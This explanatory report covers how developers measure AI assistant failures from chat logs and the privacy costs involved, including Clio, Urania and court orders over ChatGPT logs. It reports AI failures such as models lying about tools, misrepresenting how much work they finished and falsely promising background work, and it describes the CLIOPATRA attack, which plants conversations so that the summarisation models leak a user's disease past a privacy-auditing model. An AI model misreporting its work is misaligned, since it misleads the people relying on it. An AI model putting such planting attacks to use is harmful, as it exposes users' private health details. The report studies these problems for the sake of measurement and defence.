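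This accuracy is surprisingly good for a collection so unlike ordinary use. It suggests that many failures happen at similar rates across a wide range of conversations, and that outside researchers can roughly estimate which are common and which are rare. But these estimates usually aren't accurate enough to show whether a new release is better than the last, because most failure rates changed by less than a factor of three between releases. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time.

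#### Agentic failures

The estimates were worse for six kinds of misbehavior related to agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting how much work the model has finished. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with their average. An error factor can't be less than 1, so the errors for these six kinds would average at least 37, and the average over all 19 kinds would be at least 12. They call the errors "raw" without explaining the term, and a few very large errors might account for the discrepancy if they averaged the two figures in different ways.

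Forecasts for the six kinds of failure were also significantly worse on a second measure, the score that Williams and colleagues used to compare their forecasts. But for the same proportional error, that score penalizes forecasts of common failures more, and several of these failures are among the most common. WildChat therefore seems to be a poorer guide to agentic failures, though the factor of 37 may not be exact.

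This is to be expected because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting. A model has few opportunities to lie about its tools in a conversation that doesn't call for them. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in Codex, so the study doesn't show how well WildChat would predict failures in a coding agent.

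#### What the match leaves untested

The close match for ordinary chat isn't evidence of a match for the traffic that OpenAI left out. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, the "real" rates came from the filtered traffic described above, which excluded business customers and attachments. If attachments cause many failures, both samples would miss those failures and still agree. The test also covered only OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so it may be a worse guide to other companies' products.

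Besides sampling problems, outside researchers are limited because companies rarely show them a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for one kind of misalignment, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a judge model found anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehavior in artificial conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). They don't know whether both methods detect the same general tendency to misbehave or Petri's overall score depends mostly on ordinary failures. They also worried that their judge, an OpenAI model, might favor OpenAI's models.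 A different judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was OpenAI's o3, so the check doesn't rule out that bias.

### Finding what the log leaves out

Developers have to look outside the log for cases that have no chance of entering it. They can survey former users, and they can survey the general public to reach people who never used the assistant. The results of Mittal and colleagues suggest that surveys should describe specific failures instead of asking people to remember why they left. Non-response is a serious limit. If 100 of 1,000 former users reply and 60 of them say they left because of wrong answers, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent, unless the developer has some reason to think the other 900 are similar.

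Developers can use planted questions, which library researchers used to catch wrong answers, to test subjects and languages that rarely appear in the log. Zhou and colleagues did something similar for less fluent English by rewriting requests. A developer can also write questions in Papiamentu, or attach photographs of medicine labels, and check the answers. The developer then learns whether the model fails on such questions, but not how many people would ask them, and finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for.

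Recruited panels bring in real people from the missing groups. The students in Curaçao and Aruba produced conversations in Papiamentu, which would be rare in an ordinary log. But they talked for five minutes about subjects the researchers had chosen, and people may not raise private matters when they know someone will read the conversation. Panels also leave some people out. Mittal and colleagues invited 120 people, and 73 finished the study. All were experienced users of agents, 45 per cent worked in software engineering and 60 per cent had a postgraduate or professional degree. Participants also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so even a careful panel will probably under-report them.

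#### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

A developer can also estimate how many kinds of failure are still missing from a collection. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

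Here *n* is the number of failures collected and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice, to estimate the minimum number of unseen kinds:

unseen kinds ≥ *f*₁² ÷ 2*f*₂

Suppose a developer has collected 500 failures, with 12 kinds seen once and 6 seen twice. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 12 ÷ 500, or 2.4 per cent, and at least 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12 kinds are probably still unseen. Both estimates depend on how finely the developer divides the failures into kinds. They will also be too high if an AI judge mislabels a few failures and so creates false kinds that appear only once.

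Both formulas assume that new failures will arrive the same way the old ones did. Mittal and colleagues used a less formal method, searching larger and larger samples of posts until a round produced no new kinds of failure. This suggests that their list covers what people post about agents on those parts of Reddit, but a failure that nobody notices would be missing however many posts they read. Likewise, if the developer's 500 failures came from conversations without attachments, the estimate of 12 unseen kinds doesn't include any that occur only when a user uploads a file.

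## The privacy costs of reading failed conversations

Some conversations are missing from failure studies because the users didn't want anyone to read them. They have good reason to object, because a failed conversation can reveal a great deal about a person, and once a company has stored it, people may also read it for purposes other than fixing the model.

### Why failed conversations are revealing

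Users who get a poor answer often explain themselves, and each attempt adds details. Suppose the man who sleeps badly lives in a city of a million people and keeps trying until the assistant gives him something useful:

| What he reveals | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the city he lives in | Everyone | 1,000,000 |
| He takes a particular blood-pressure tablet | 1 in 50 | 20,000 |
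| He is a man of 52 | 1 in 150 | 133 |
| He drives a night bus | 1 in 500 | 0.3 |

The shares are invented, and multiplying them assumes the facts are unrelated, but by the last message he is probably the only person in the city who fits the description. He never gives his name, so software that removes names and phone numbers would leave the description intact.

Successful conversations can be just as personal as failed ones, because an assistant that interviews users well also draws out personal details. But some methods of finding failures are especially likely to turn up sensitive conversations. OpenAI's search for worsening moods, for example, found a message begging for a gift card. Programmers whose code won't run may paste in a whole file, including any passwords in it.

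In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used a model to grade 5,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude by how easily someone could identify the people in them. About 10 per cent contained information that pointed to an individual, a small group or a specific organisation. The researchers did not grade failed conversations separately, so it is only a reasonable guess that the share is higher among them.

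### AOL's search logs and the library's shredder

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each username with a number. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the *New York Times* identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and several people with her surname, as well as for numb fingers and single men of 60. AOL withdrew the file, but people had already copied it.

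The number exposed her because it linked all her searches. AOL could have given every search a new number, but researchers would have lost the sequences of reworded searches that make logs useful for studying failure. Chat records are harder to protect because a single conversation already links everything the user wrote in it.

Libraries have traditionally kept less information about their users. The American Library Association's 1939 code of ethics required librarians to keep private information about patrons confidential. Many libraries delete the record linking a borrower to a book once the book is returned, and some began shredding records daily after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 widened the government's access to them.

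Libraries can do this with fairly little loss of privacy because they can often learn from a question without knowing who asked it. The librarians in Lake Charles used notes on each question's subject and class to plan purchases. An AI developer has a harder choice, because the man's age and the tablets he takes are part of his question. Without those details, nobody can tell that a list of common causes was a bad answer.

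### Who can read a stored conversation

Several groups of people may see a conversation after the user closes the window:

- *Staff.* Tamkin and colleagues explain that a small number of Anthropic employees can open conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the company's usage policy.
- *AI judges.* A judge has no curiosity about the neighbours, but its reports can pass details on. OpenAI's judges quote evidence for each problem, so anyone who reads the report also reads part of the conversation.
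- *Contractors.* Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. This is an allegation, not a finding.
- *Courts.* Conversations with a chatbot can become evidence and lack legal protection, as TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns.
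- *Intruders.* Anyone who breaks into the company's systems can take whatever it has kept there.
- *The public.* Researchers publish some conversations with the users' agreement, as with WildChat, and companies publish summaries of others.

Much of the research on protecting users concerns the last group. The goal is to let analysts, and eventually the public, learn from conversations without seeing any of them.

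### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio is Anthropic's system for this, now renamed Anthropic Insights. It turns a large sample of conversations into descriptions of groups:

1. *Extract features.* A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. The man's conversation might become "find out whether a medicine is causing insomnia". Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
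2. *Cluster.* The system groups conversations whose descriptions are similar in meaning.
3. *Drop small clusters.* It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so that one person's 60 attempts at the same task don't form a group.
4. *Summarise.* A second model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
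5. *Audit.* Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the system removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

Models then arrange the clusters into a hierarchy. An analyst can color the clusters by the share of conversations in which Claude refused, to quickly find subjects where it refuses unusually often. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 per cent into the right broad category.

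The share of records with private information fell from about 10 per cent in the raw conversations to 1.5 per cent after the first step, and no final summary scored below 4 for privacy. But a model did the grading, so these results are only as reliable as that model is at recognising what could identify someone.

Clio also makes failures harder to verify. In guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. The resulting clusters can make ordinary conversations look like failures. An analyst would notice this quickly in the transcripts but might miss it with only the summaries. Anthropic recommends always allowing "nothing notable" as an answer.

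### An attack on the summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private information from such summaries by planting conversations among those the system analyses. They attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's. They targeted 100 artificial medical conversations, mixing each with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target user's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

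The results depended heavily on which family of models ran the system:

| Models running Clio | Targets whose disease the attacker named with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

When the attacker always had to guess, the success rate against the Claude models was 39 per cent. But a model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed correctly 22 per cent of the time, so the 17 per cent rate for confident answers is the better measure of what leaked.

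Larger samples offered more protection. Against the Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could name the disease with confidence for 26 per cent of targets in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent in 10,000 and 2 per cent in 100,000, though the breach is still serious for that 2 per cent.

The privacy audit flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted the disease, and it gave more than half of them the top grade. The auditing model's explanation was that ages, genders and symptoms are common information. Each is common on its own, but together they can identify one person.

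#### How practical the attack is

In August 2026, Anthropic published summaries from a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR used the system to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic staff checked every summary first. The company also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

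Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It announces the period it sampled only after a study, and most planted conversations would not be sampled. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000. An attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to plant about 49,000, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled.

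Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's details in advance. They also point out that the Imperial College test did not consider an attacker with both the ability and the motive to plant conversations. Both sides seem to have a point. The published data seems to pose little danger to any particular user, but that is because the attack is impractical, and the audit failed to catch leaks it should have caught.

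### Formal guarantees and what they cost

*Differential privacy* replaces the judgement of a model with a mathematical limit. It requires that the published results would be almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. If *M* is the procedure that produces the results, *x* and *x*′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, and *E* is any set of possible results, then:

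Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

The number *ε*, called the privacy budget, limits how much one conversation can affect the output, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If a summary had a 10 per cent chance of appearing without the man's conversation, then with *ε* = 0.04 and no allowance, including his conversation could raise that chance to 10.4 per cent at most. With *ε* = 5, the limit is 148 times the original chance, which has no effect here because it exceeds 100 per cent.

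Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built *Urania*, a system like Clio that has such a guarantee. It adds random noise when it places the clusters and counts their members. For each sampled conversation, a model picks at most five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts too. Another model then writes the summary from only the most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

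They ran it on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio survived. Adding up the budgets for all the steps gives:

| Total *ε* | Topics that survived |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Tightening the setting from 17 to 14 removed only 11 per cent of the clusters but 36 per cent of the topic coverage, so the noise may be removing certain kinds of conversation first. Even the strictest setting, with its factor of 148, provides a weak formal privacy guarantee.

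Weak privacy guarantees may still stop a real attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with *ε* = 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100 per cent against Clio in the same test.

Google has since used a much tighter privacy budget. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, with a total *ε* of at most 0.04. In conversations about images for social media, people started again with nearly the same request about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Starting again is a kind of reformulation, which is a common sign of failure, so a company can measure at least one such sign without anybody reading a prompt.

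The study did not compare its topics with those of a non-private system, so it doesn't show how much the tighter privacy budget worsened them. Noise prevented precise comparisons of some measures, such as word counts. The researchers also removed conversations that fitted none of their categories, and these might well have included unfamiliar failures.

#### People who try again

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but someone whose requests keep failing may start many. For *k* conversations, the limit grows to *e*^(*kε*). With *ε* = 0.04, the limit is 1.04 for a person with one conversation in the data and 2.7 for a person with 25. The protection is therefore weakest for the people who tried most often. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes a system that limits each user's total contribution before adding noise, so that the guarantee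 covers all of a user's conversations together.

### Rare failures disappear in the crowd

Clio and Urania protect people by publishing only what many conversations have in common. This conflicts with the search for rare failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a million conversations will contain about ten cases, and a minimum cluster size of 50 will hide them all.

Google used a minimum of 50 in the image study. Anthropic does not publish its minimum, but if it were also 50, the limits would be:

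| Conversations in the sample | Expected cases of a 1-in-100,000 failure | Rarest failure expected to reach 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 (each study in Anthropic's pilot) | 2.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2,100,000 (Google's image study) | 21 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 100,000 |

With five million conversations, the failure would still reach 50 cases only about half the time. For a 95 per cent chance, the developer would need about 6.2 million. All the cases must also fall into the same cluster, and a system that groups conversations by subject will scatter them. False promises of background work, for example, might occur in conversations about spreadsheets, essays and travel. If they were spread evenly over 20 subjects, the developer would need 20 times as many conversations for each cluster to have the same chance of reaching 50 cases. Clustering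 by what went wrong, as OpenAI does with its judges' findings, avoids this part of the problem.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. The conflict between protecting privacy and finding rare failures will probably grow, because Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially after the Imperial College test. If a minimum rose from 50 to 500, a failure would have to be ten times as common to be visible.

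#### Finding a failure and counting it

The conflict is less severe once the developer knows which failure to look for. An AI judge can check every conversation for that failure, and the developer can publish the total with noise added. If each conversation adds at most one to the count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 ÷ *ε*. For ten true cases, the published figure would typically be off by one or two at *ε* = 1 and by about 35 at *ε* = 0.04, which is too much noise to detect them.

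A rare failure can be easier to detect under a formal privacy guarantee than under a minimum group size, provided the privacy budget isn't too tight and the judge is accurate. But engineers can't learn from a count why the model failed, or use it to discover a failure that nobody has thought to look for. A summary built from 200 keywords is also unlikely to describe a new kind of failure.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Using this method, it found a network of accounts producing spam. A developer could search for rare model failures in the same way, but the summaries would no longer protect users, who would have to rely on the company to control access.

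Such controls have already hindered engineers. In September 2025, Anthropic published a report on three bugs that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its internal privacy rules limited how and when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly those not reported as feedback. The company's tests had also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The engineers therefore had complaints but limited access to examples of the problem.

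A developer can sometimes reproduce a failure without the original conversation. If a judge reports only that the model falsely promised to work in the background, staff can write their own requests and see whether it does so again. This would work less well for the man with insomnia, unless the judge also reported that the problem involved a medicine the model never asked about.

### What users have agreed to

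Asking users for permission avoids much of this difficulty, but companies ask for several things at once. Under Anthropic's consumer terms from autumn 2025, users choose whether it may train models on their conversations. It can keep the data for up to five years if they agree, and it removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days if they refuse. According to OpenAI's help pages that year, it could train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user switched off a setting, and it had a similar 30-day period for removing deleted chats. Both companies make exceptions for legal and safety reasons.

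Conversations may still be studied when users don't allow them to be used for training. For the August 2026 pilot, Anthropic limited the coding sample to people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, but it describes no such limit for the ordinary Claude conversations. Its 2024 policy allowed it to analyse conversations in aggregate, separately from training, though users who switched off training might reasonably have expected that to stop the analysis too.

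A feedback button can share more than the user intends. In 2025, both companies' policies treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to keep or use the whole conversation, and OpenAI applied this even to people who had opted out of training. The man might press thumbs-down because the last answer was useless, and so share his age, his tablets and his job. Very few users ever press the button, so the conversations collected this way are also a biased sample.

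Companies also rely on consent in court. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to a privacy suit by arguing that the user had accepted terms stating that it may disclose prompts to third parties. Even if that argument succeeds in court, her acceptance of the terms is poor evidence that she expected a stranger to read her conversations.

### ChatGPT logs in court

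A court order may prevent a company from deleting conversations as it promised. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other news organisations joined the suit. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted.

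OpenAI objected that this forced it to abandon long-standing privacy norms. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, noting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, after several months in which OpenAI had kept chats that users deleted.

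The next dispute was over who could read the logs. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed the plaintiffs' work, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were relevant. OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and produce only those, but Wang refused, and Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

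Wang reasoned that unrelated conversations could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she thought three safeguards were enough to protect users: a sample of 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

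The smaller sample protects occasional users more than frequent ones. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and chose 20 million at random, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. A person with ten conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and a person with 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance. The restrictions on use add protection that the AOL release lacked, because the lawyers may not publish what they read. Removing identifying details is weaker protection, because the remaining text can still identify someone, as Thelma Arnold's searches identified her.

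Removing more identifying details can also make conversations less useful. The news organisations allege that OpenAI redacted the sample so heavily that it became unusable, and that it already had about 78 million de-identified conversations for its own use, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In July 2026, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse it of deleting logs and concealing its search tools. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

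### Reading more or collecting less

The best argument for reading more conversations is that complaints miss the failures users don't notice. If a developer never reads conversations like the one with the man who gave up coffee, its model will keep giving the same answer to other people with the same tablets. Anthropic argues more broadly that sharing no data would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind".

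Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues the opposite in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". He adds that a company should not keep data longer than it needs. Courts and thieves can't obtain a conversation that no longer exists, and this protection doesn't depend on an auditing model or on how a judge weighs competing interests.

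These positions conflict less than they appear to, because measuring failures takes far fewer conversations than companies store. The rate of even a one-in-100,000 failure can be estimated well from about ten million replies, which is 0.05 per cent of 20 billion. A company could keep a random sample of conversations from people who had agreed to it, delete the rest quickly, and still know roughly how often its model fails in that group.

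A company that keeps only a sample of conversations and deletes the rest would lose some useful information. A sample large enough for English may contain almost nothing in Papiamentu. Keeping a judge's labels for the deleted conversations would help only with kinds of failure that were already known. And if the company discovers in December that its model has been giving dangerous advice about a medicine since June, it can use the sample to estimate how many people received the advice, but it can no longer find most of them to warn them.
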